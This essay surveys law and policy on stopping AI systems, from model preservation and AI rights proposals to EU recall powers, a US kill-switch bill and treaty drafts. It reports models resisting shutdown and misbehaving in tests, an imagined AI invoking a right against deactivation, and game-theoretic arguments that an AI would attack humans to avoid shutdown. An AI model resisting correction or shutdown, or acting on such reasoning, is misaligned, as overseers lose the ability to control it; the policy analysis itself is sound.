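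Anthropic gave the possible welfare of its models as one reason to store them instead of destroying them when they are replaced, and called it speculative. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and sometimes turned to misconduct when it had no other way to prevent it. A model may have less reason to resist replacement if it will be stored instead of destroyed.

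Under its commitments, Anthropic can still withdraw a model whenever it likes, without anyone's agreement. The commitments cover only what it does with the model's file afterwards. That makes the policy affordable to keep, because storing an old model costs very little, while running one for the public takes money and effort year after year.

The low cost of preservation is also the best argument against treating the policy as real protection, because a stored file does nothing. If a model matters because it has experiences or pursues goals, permanent storage differs little from deletion for that model. Preservation does keep open the chance to correct a mistake, if somebody later decides to use it. The promise is voluntary and could lapse if the company closes. It does not cover experimental versions that never see significant use, or whatever a running copy holds in working memory. If the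 model is dangerous, a thief could steal the preserved file and run it.

### A declaration written with three language models

Outsiders find it hard to tell what a machine needs, so one approach is to ask it. Tomlinson and Torrance, an informatics professor and a law professor, reasoned that AI would be best suited to state its own rights, just as humans were best placed to write human rights. They gave the June 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the opening part of their article, then asked each model for a list of rights parallel to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. ChatGPT merged the lists, and the models reviewed and revised the result until all three agreed on 21 articles.

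Article 1 gives all AI entities a right to operate "without unwarranted deactivation or corruption", within their designed parameters. How strongly this protects them depends largely on the word "unwarranted", which the declaration does not define. The article could forbid only pointless shutdowns, which few operators would want anyway, or it could require operators to prove that a shutdown is justified. The limit to designed parameters would probably exclude the password-collecting copies in the Canadian case, since collecting passwords was hardly what their engineers designed them to do.

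Tomlinson and Torrance illustrate the article with an imaginary AI that has managed the world's critical infrastructure for five years. It has prevented disasters, saved energy and broken no rules. A newly elected government distrusts AI and wants human managers back. The AI objects that switching it off would violate Article 1. The two professors leave the case undecided, but under the strong reading, voters would need more than an election victory to end a machine's part in running their country.

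Article 18 is titled "Right to Human Oversight", but the right belongs to the AI. In high-stakes work, the system may request and receive human guidance "as an advisory input", and it keeps the power to decide. In the accompanying scenario, an AI judge asks for human help with a difficult criminal case, and the court's managers are reluctant to provide it. A right to such help could be useful, but it gives humans no power to step in uninvited or to carry out the prompt shutdown that the Pro-Human AI Declaration demands.

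Article 19, the "Right to Cessation under Ethical Due Process", is just as easy to misread. It concerns an AI that wants to stop itself, for example because its work might cause severe unintended harm. Under the article, such a system "may have" the right to stop after a transparent legal process has considered milder steps. In the scenario, an AI that runs a large investment fund concludes that its own trading could destabilise whole sectors of the economy and asks to stop. The firm that owns it refuses because it would lose money. Unless somebody arranged a temporary halt, the fund could keep making trades that the AI considered dangerous until the legal process ended. None of the 21 articles sets out how people may shut an AI down.

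The declaration is weak evidence of what an AI needs, mainly because of how Tomlinson and Torrance obtained it. Before asking the models anything, they supplied their own case for AI rights and a human declaration to imitate. They describe no comparison run in which the models read the opposite case or received a neutral question. The agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses would be, because the models had learned from much of the same human writing and were revising a shared draft.

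Another list suggests how much the result can vary. Tomlinson and Torrance found an earlier set of AI rights in two YouTube videos. According to the videos' notes, several language models had signed it, but its exact origin is unknown. It includes acceptance of AI as a living being, social security and the right to own property, none of which appears in the new declaration. Some of the new articles read more like a company's ethics policy than a machine's needs. Article 14, for example, calls for AI operations to limit their damage to the environment.

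Tomlinson and Torrance make a more general argument that does not depend on the models. They argue that one party can gain rights without another losing out. Societies have become more just by extending rights to excluded groups, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person. They reject the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's objection that humanising machines dehumanises people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. Their reply may be fair for rights such as freedom from cruelty, but it works less well for a right to keep running, because somebody has to supply the electricity and computers, and somebody loses the power to say no. Salib and Goldstein think a right against shutdown would fail because of this burden.

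### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on grounds that would hold even for a machine with no inner life. Their argument concerns AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and have what they call moderate power, which means they have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but could lose a great deal in an open conflict. They judged that the systems available when they wrote were weaker than this, since people could still reliably control them.

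Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may alter or delete it at will. A company has strong reason to do so when the system's goals differ from the company's. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. But an AI cannot achieve its goals after people switch it off, so it has reason to resist shutdown. Courts and police would take the owner's side, which gives the AI reason to treat people in general as opponents. The company therefore gets the benefit of the shutdown while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

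Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Human attacks include shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI. An AI attack is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side has reason to make its attack decisive, because an opponent that survives can hit back. The payoffs are as follows, with higher numbers better for that side.

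| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans are going to attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans are going to ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. So attacking is better for the AI whatever the humans do, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. Both sides attack and get a total of 2,000, when they would have gotten 6,000 by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to be destroyed.

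The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that an attacker can seize what the loser had, that fighting destroys part of it, and that striking is better than having to defend. The model also treats all of humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different game might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest kind to escape.

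The most questionable step for a shutdown rule is counting every shutdown as an all-out attack. Deleting a model is different from pausing it for a week when the company keeps the file and has a record of restarting paused models. If an AI could rely on being restarted, its payoff from staying peaceful would be well above zero.

### Why a promise not to switch it off would fail

The obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will destroy it. Salib and Goldstein test a right not to be permanently turned off or deleted, which they say could also include a right to keep its goals. This is close to the consensus-to-stop rule, except that no world vote could lift the protection. The right would still let the company make the AI work for it all day, or give nearly all its computers to a successor, leaving the old model with very little computing power.

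In their model, the promise changes one outcome. When humans exploit the AI and it obeys, it now gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. The resulting peace depends on the exploitation. If people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them, against 3,000 for keeping the peace.

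The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose war is somewhat more destructive, so that a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves the humans with less than 2,999, but they can get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. No division of the 3,999 satisfies both sides, so lawmakers cannot produce a safe result however they word the right.

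The AI would also have to believe the promise. Protecting a machine costs its owners money, and more generous protection costs more. A strategic AI would expect people to repeal the law once that became profitable. It would expect this even more if its power were growing, since people might prefer to crush it while they still could. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the "Thucydides Trap", named after the historian who thought Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens made war inevitable.

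A worldwide rule might be more believable than a national law, because no single legislature could repeal it. But states can leave treaties or break them, and in an emergency the country with the data centre could shut the system down before anyone objected. And if protection harms people more than it benefits them, that would still be true if all 193 members of the United Nations promised it.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

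Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems rights that corporations already have. They would start with contract rights, because a contract can leave both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. At present nobody could enforce such a deal on the AI's behalf, and its owner could confiscate the proceeds or forbid the deal.

They favor small contracts over a grand one in which humans and AI promise never to fight, because a court can enforce small contracts. If either side broke the grand contract by destroying the other, there would be no court left to hear the case, or nobody left to sue. In their example of a small contract, a buyer and a seller each gain 3 from an honest exchange. Without a contract, either could do better by cheating, so neither trades and each is left with 1. If a court can penalize cheating, both prefer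 to deal honestly.

Each exchange earns a side only 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas exchanges can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

The other rights exist to make contracts worth having. Without property rights, an AI could not keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue for harm under tort law to bargain freely, because an offer from someone who may lawfully destroy it is closer to a threat. Tort law provides much of the same protection as a right against deletion, but usually by making whoever did the harm pay compensation. A company would not need permission before destroying an AI, but it would face a lawsuit if it did so wrongly.

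They would withhold several rights that people take for granted. An AI with a right to improve itself could suddenly become far stronger than its trading partners. A right to privacy would let it develop new abilities in secret, and a right to reproduce would let it outnumber humans by copying itself. They make no firm recommendation on voting and free speech.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

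There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most scholars of war also find that economic ties between countries make conflict less likely. But these studies covered only humans, who cannot copy themselves or expect to outgrow the need for trade, as a machine intelligence might.

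Peace in the trading game also depends on how much each exchange is worth and how long both sides expect trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein value a distant exchange as much as the next one, and say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, whether through impatience or because something might end the trade, a series that starts at 3 adds up to at most 3/*r*. This limit exceeds 5,000 only when *r* is below 0.0006, or 0.06% per exchange. At higher discounts, no number of exchanges is enough. If the first exchange were worth 300 instead of 3, *r* could be anything below 6%.

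The argument depends on the game having no known last round. An AI that could foresee the day when humans had nothing left to sell would have reason to attack then, and people who also foresaw that day would have reason to attack earlier.

Whether that day comes depends on what humans can still offer. Salib and Goldstein expect AI eventually to do every economically valuable task more efficiently than people, but they think trade could continue through comparative advantage. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its own computing power for work it valued more.

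This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Even an AI short of chips might not need people for long, if specialised copies and cheaper hardware made a machine worker cost less than a human needs to live on.

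The most serious objection is that an AI could use the rights to fund the attack they are meant to prevent. It could trade peacefully for years, use the profits to grow stronger, and turn on people once it had nothing to fear from them. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight or spend its wealth on weapons or political influence. It might also have to log its computing and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much a breach had helped the AI gain power that people could not control, since the breach might cause no immediate harm.

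They add that without rights the conflict would happen anyway, so at worst the rights delay it, though the AI may be harder to beat by then. This defence depends on their first table being right. If engineers can keep an AI without rights under control, or if a reliably kept promise of pauses and restarts removes its reason to attack, the conflict was not inevitable. Giving the system money and legal standing would then create a new danger.

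People could grant AI systems these rights and still keep the off switch. Salib and Goldstein think that even an unreliable global switch would help keep the peace, because an AI that might lose everything has more reason to keep trading. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people. They expect humans to override the rights if AI systems do something truly frightening, and they find this less troubling than overriding human rights, because the AI rights are meant to keep humans safe. But a strategic AI could work this out too, and it would trust its rights only as long as it expected people to keep gaining more from trade than from switching it off.

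## The view that whoever runs a system must be able to stop it at once

The opposite view has far better-known supporters. They think whoever runs a powerful AI system must be able to stop it immediately, without international permission. Software can do damage in minutes, while governments may need days just to convene, so a shutdown that needs permission may come too late.

They also argue that it makes little sense to hold a company or government responsible for a machine it was not allowed to stop. If the password-collecting copies in the invented Canadian case emptied somebody's bank account, the victim would blame the company that ran them, and perhaps the government that failed to step in.

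A company also needs to be able to correct its own mistakes. Suppose the trouble began when the Canadian company released a faulty update. Its engineers would normally restore the previous version within hours. If the consensus-to-stop rule covered pauses, they would have to explain their error to 193 governments and leave the faulty version running until those governments agreed. Software companies often withdraw bad updates, so the rule would delay routine repairs as well as emergency responses.

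### The termination principle

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. The guidelines require an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In an explanatory memo, The Public Voice calls this duty the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system.

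The weakness of this duty is that an institution that has lost control of a system may also be unable to shut it down. Semafor reported that some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

A more recent version applies earlier, when engineers design the system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. One of its examples of a possible red line is the "termination principle", which would forbid anyone to develop an AI system that people could not shut down at once after losing meaningful control of it. Developers would have to build a reliable off switch in advance. Neither text defines termination, and a pause would seem to satisfy both, so an operator could comply and still keep the model's weights.

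More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but the text they signed does not mention termination. The signatories ask governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The termination principle appears only in the campaign's answers to common questions, where the organisers say that they do not focus on endorsing any specific red line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's view.

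Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly who supports the call, uses the language of first contact. He writes that humanity "has never met intelligence higher than ours" but will within a few years, and he concludes that people lack the regulations and safeguards they need. Defenders of a contact rule for AI start from much the same comparison, but Kőrösi supports a campaign for limits on the machine.

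The campaign also cites the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier statement from Beijing by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and Western countries. The statement says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It also sets limits on seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators.

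The Beijing statement has no shutdown clause. Its nearest equivalent is a proposal that developers register their most powerful models and training runs with their own governments, giving those governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would also have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The limit on copying matters for shutdown too, because a system is hard to shut down fully if nobody knows where all its copies are.

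The idea of a stop button also has support in China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, quotes a Chinese statement that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The statement leaves open whether a company, a state or a group of states should press it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

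*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes further than the Beijing statement in requiring an off switch and in rejecting legal rights for machines. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have signed it. The individuals include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations.

Its off-switch clause gives the power to "human operators" and does not mention permission from other countries. It also does not specify when an operator must use the switch, or whether shutting a system down includes deleting it. A separate clause says that, for highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control, independent overseers should have real authority to "understand, prohibit, and override", so that the company does not decide alone.

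Under the clause headed "No AI Personhood", AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Legal personhood lets a person, or an entity such as a company, own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The ban would therefore rule out the main rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems in the hope of keeping the peace.

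Under the second part, engineers should not build a machine that deserves personhood. This is a concession to the other side, because the rule would be unnecessary unless such a machine were at least conceivable. If an engineer built one anyway, perhaps by accident, it would still have no legal status under the first part. The declaration contains no guidance on how people should then treat it, which matters most when they are deciding whether to delete it.

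The organisers also polled 1,004 likely American voters. 80% wanted humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. These options are broad, and someone who favoured human control could still want other countries to have a say before a company deleted a possibly conscious system. The published results do not show how voters would divide on that question.

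### What the European Commission can do

Under its AI Act, the European Union has an explicit power to remove a general-purpose AI model from its market. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

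The European Commission works through its AI Office, which usually begins by asking a company for information. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Under the Act's definitions for AI systems, a withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and a recall also aims to disable it for existing ones. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer its own measures to reduce the risk.

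The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to a recall, and the dialogue is optional, so in principle the Commission could act quickly.

The AI Office has started cautiously. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies received a separate set about their training data and copyright.

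The European Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

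The Commission's resources are modest, with 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A recall could also cause political problems, since most of the best-known providers are American. After Brussels announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

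The Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but a withdrawal or recall applies only to the EU market. In the Canadian case, the Commission could get the system out of Irish hospitals but could not stop it from directing ships in Singapore. The company might withdraw the system everywhere, or it might give up its European customers and keep running it elsewhere.

### How Washington stopped a model for the whole world

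The United States has already caused a worldwide stop without a law written for the purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

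Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying with the directive. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce had issued it, and the models came back on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says the suspension lasted 19 days and the models returned with new safeguards and changes to access.

This was a forced shutdown in the sense that the government stopped a system against its operator's will, and it did so without asking any other country to agree. It could reach customers everywhere because Anthropic is an American company, and it could not have done the same to a Chinese company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

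Anthropic complied but argued that the decision was wrong. The letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak was narrow, had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and showed nothing that other companies' models could not do. Anthropic said that if every such discovery led to a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing advanced models.

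Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have known things it left out of the letter. But even while objecting to a shutdown, the company accepted that a single government may order one. It disputed the evidence and the procedure, and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

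### A proposed American power to order a shutdown

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a procedure for shutting down AI systems. Lieu says in his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

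These companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so the password-collecting copies would probably qualify even if no one had lost money yet.

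The company could challenge the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. It would have to preserve the model's weights, so it could restart the system if a court overturned the order.

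This sequence addresses much of what worries supporters of the consensus-to-stop rule, who fear that one party will make an irreversible decision in haste. Under the bill, only the pause is decided quickly, and the review happens while the system is off and its weights are safe. Other countries would still have no formal say, so a foreign hospital that relied on the system would depend on the American secretary to consider its patients.

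The bill authorises investigations abroad only where other applicable law permits them. An order to an American company could still stop the copies it runs in foreign data centres, but not those run independently by others. This would be a serious limit if the company had published the model's weights.

American state laws are weaker on this point. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not expressly allow any official to order a model switched off. In 2024, the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports. Both states can enforce their laws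 against companies based elsewhere that do business in the state, but neither has direct authority over a data centre in Ireland or Singapore.

### An operator that will not stop

Operators who can stop a system may still choose not to. A company loses money as soon as it switches off a popular product, while most of the harm from leaving it on may fall on strangers. Companies paused some of their own AI work in 2026, but a company that feared losing customers to a rival might wait for more evidence.

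Fines may not change this calculation for the largest companies. Under the American bill, a company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is more than fourteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, which makes $500 million a year from the technology. But a company with more than $7.3 billion a year in revenue from the technology would make more each day than the maximum fine. The European maximum, 3% of annual turnover, equals about eleven days of revenue.

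These figures overstate the temptation, because revenue is not profit and the attorney general could also sue the company under the American bill. But they do show that an outside authority needs to back the operator's off switch. The supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration seem to agree, since they want independent oversight as well as an off switch. A worldwide ban on unilateral shutdown would make the problem worse, because a company that wanted to keep a profitable system running would only need to persuade a few friendly governments to withhold consent.

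### An operator that stops too easily

The opposite danger is that an operator or government stops a system that other people need. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, the model it disabled in June. Customers could fall back on its other models, which kept running, but businesses that had built their work around Fable 5 had no warning and no date for its return. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the American bill raises similar worries for businesses.

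This is probably the best practical argument for consulting other countries. In the Canadian case, Irish patients and Singaporean shipping companies could suffer from a decision made in Canada by people they cannot vote out. They have a fair claim to be heard, but it is less clear that they should be able to forbid the shutdown, because the people whose passwords the system is stealing have a claim too, and many of them may also live outside Canada.

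Much of the harm can be prevented without giving anyone a veto. The American bill would require officials to consider slower measures, such as limiting a system's speed or disabling one of its abilities, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. When writing the rules, they would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to notify its users as far as it could. A hospital that had practised working without the system for a day would be much safer than one that relied on a United Nations vote.

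### Who answers for the harm

The Pro-Human AI Declaration says developers and deployers should be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and nobody should be able to avoid liability by blaming the AI. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. These clauses fit a company that leaves a dangerous system running, but the declaration does not specifically address harm caused by a shutdown. The American bill does not provide compensation for users after a mistaken shutdown order, and it does not protect a company that obeys one from their claims.

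In the Canadian case, the company would have little excuse if it knew about the passwords and left the copies running to protect its income. If it stopped them and an Irish hospital had to postpone operations, the company's liability would depend on what it had promised in its contract and whether the hospital had kept a backup. If the Canadian government had ordered the stop on poor evidence, there is a good case for making the government pay, because the public would have benefited from its caution and a few hospitals and shipping companies should not bear the whole cost.

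The law also has to avoid punishing a company for shutting its system down when that is the safer choice. A company that must compensate every customer for an interruption, but seldom pays for harm to outsiders, will hesitate to use its off switch. Lawmakers could excuse a reasonable emergency stop while still holding the company liable for having no backup plan.

A consensus-to-stop rule would make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose Canada asked to stop the system, Singapore refused, and the copies then used the stolen passwords to shut down a power grid in Brazil. The company and Canada could both say that the rule had forbidden them to act, and Singapore could say that it had only cast a vote, based on the best information it had. The Brazilians would have nobody to sue unless the rule also made states pay for the harm their refusals caused. A state that accepted this liability would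 probably be more reluctant to use its veto.

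## The view that states should agree in advance to stop dangerous systems together

The consensus-to-stop rule makes international agreement a condition for stopping a system. Many people who fear advanced AI instead want governments to agree to stop AI development everywhere at once. Under such an agreement, nobody would build a new system if governments could not agree on whether it was safe.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. They think present methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that a superintelligence with the wrong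 goals could plausibly wipe out humanity. The agreement would halt work on superintelligence until researchers had solved such problems, which might take decades.

### Limits on computing, chips and research

The parties would promise not to build or use superintelligence, which the draft defines as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability or confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore limit the computing used in training, measured in basic arithmetical operations.

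Using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model would be illegal. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train a model with less than 10²². Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the maximum to train. People could keep using it and the 50 to 100 other models over the limit, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and can't take them back.

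Chips are easier to count than software, so most enforcement depends on them. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²² in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A smaller, undeclared cluster could be used to train a modest model undetected, but training a forbidden one would take more than two years.

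New AI chips come from a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether a data centre was running an old model, which would be legal, or training a large new one. They could measure its power use, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of its declared work to check the result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

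Better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could produce it in a week. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

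The agreement would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would not restrict research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. According to the draft, the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them.

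### Who would have to agree

An Executive Council would run the agreement and decide by consensus. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing before it could begin.

This specifies most of what the consensus-to-stop rule leaves out. Anyone can work out beforehand whether a model falls under the rules, because the test is a number of operations. Training, chip transfers and some kinds of research need permission, but stopping a system does not. A training run cannot begin until two named countries have both approved it. A government that discovers an illegal run must halt it immediately and may let it resume only with the technical body's approval.

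The draft covers systems that are already running in much less detail. In the Canadian case, the company could lawfully keep an old model running in declared data centres, and collecting passwords would not in itself break the limits on training. Ireland and Singapore would have no duty to help Canada stop the system. To retrain the system not to steal passwords, the company would need American and Chinese approval for anything above 10²² operations, so repairing a dangerous system could take more diplomacy than stopping it. Neither the thresholds nor the research rules take account of the system's own interests, and the draft does not require anyone who stops a model to keep its weights.

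Consensus also limits the council's power over its own members. The technical body may pause a training run that shows worrying results, but either country can veto its decisions. Its director may tighten the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Both countries must also consent to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, so each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country's intelligence services monitor the other.

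Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party could sabotage or attack the country's data centres without a prior vote, even though the agreement is built on consensus. The council would review the attack afterwards.

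### A treaty that decides by majority

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sums up their view of superintelligence. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same computing thresholds and much of the same wording as the MIRI agreement, but a different way of making decisions. They say they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

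| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones |
| Starting a monitored training run | Both countries' inspectors must approve | The agency approves, and 30 days without an answer counts as approval |
| Pausing the run | The technical body, subject to either country's veto | The agency |
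| Keeping an emergency change for more than 30 days | Both countries must agree | Majority vote |
| Challenge inspection | Both countries must agree | Majority vote |

Eight votes would pass a decision if the whole council attended. With a quorum of only ten members, six could tighten the limits on computing. The council would first spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus on such changes. No country would have a veto, so the council could act over the objections of both the United States and China. That makes deadlock less likely, but it is also harder to imagine either country signing. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries control because no agreement would work without them and because a small council can change the rules faster.

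The treaty is more lenient than the MIRI draft when nobody decides. Its agency can extend the thirty days as often as it likes, but a training run goes ahead if the agency fails to answer. Under the MIRI draft, the run would have to wait for two signatures.

### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence.

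*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that would begin with each country publicly declaring its computing facilities and the whole world temporarily stopping the training of new models while governments negotiated. The group rejects a permanent halt as its first choice because it expects one to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. A longer halt would also give secret projects more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement may not last as long as they want, but they think five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

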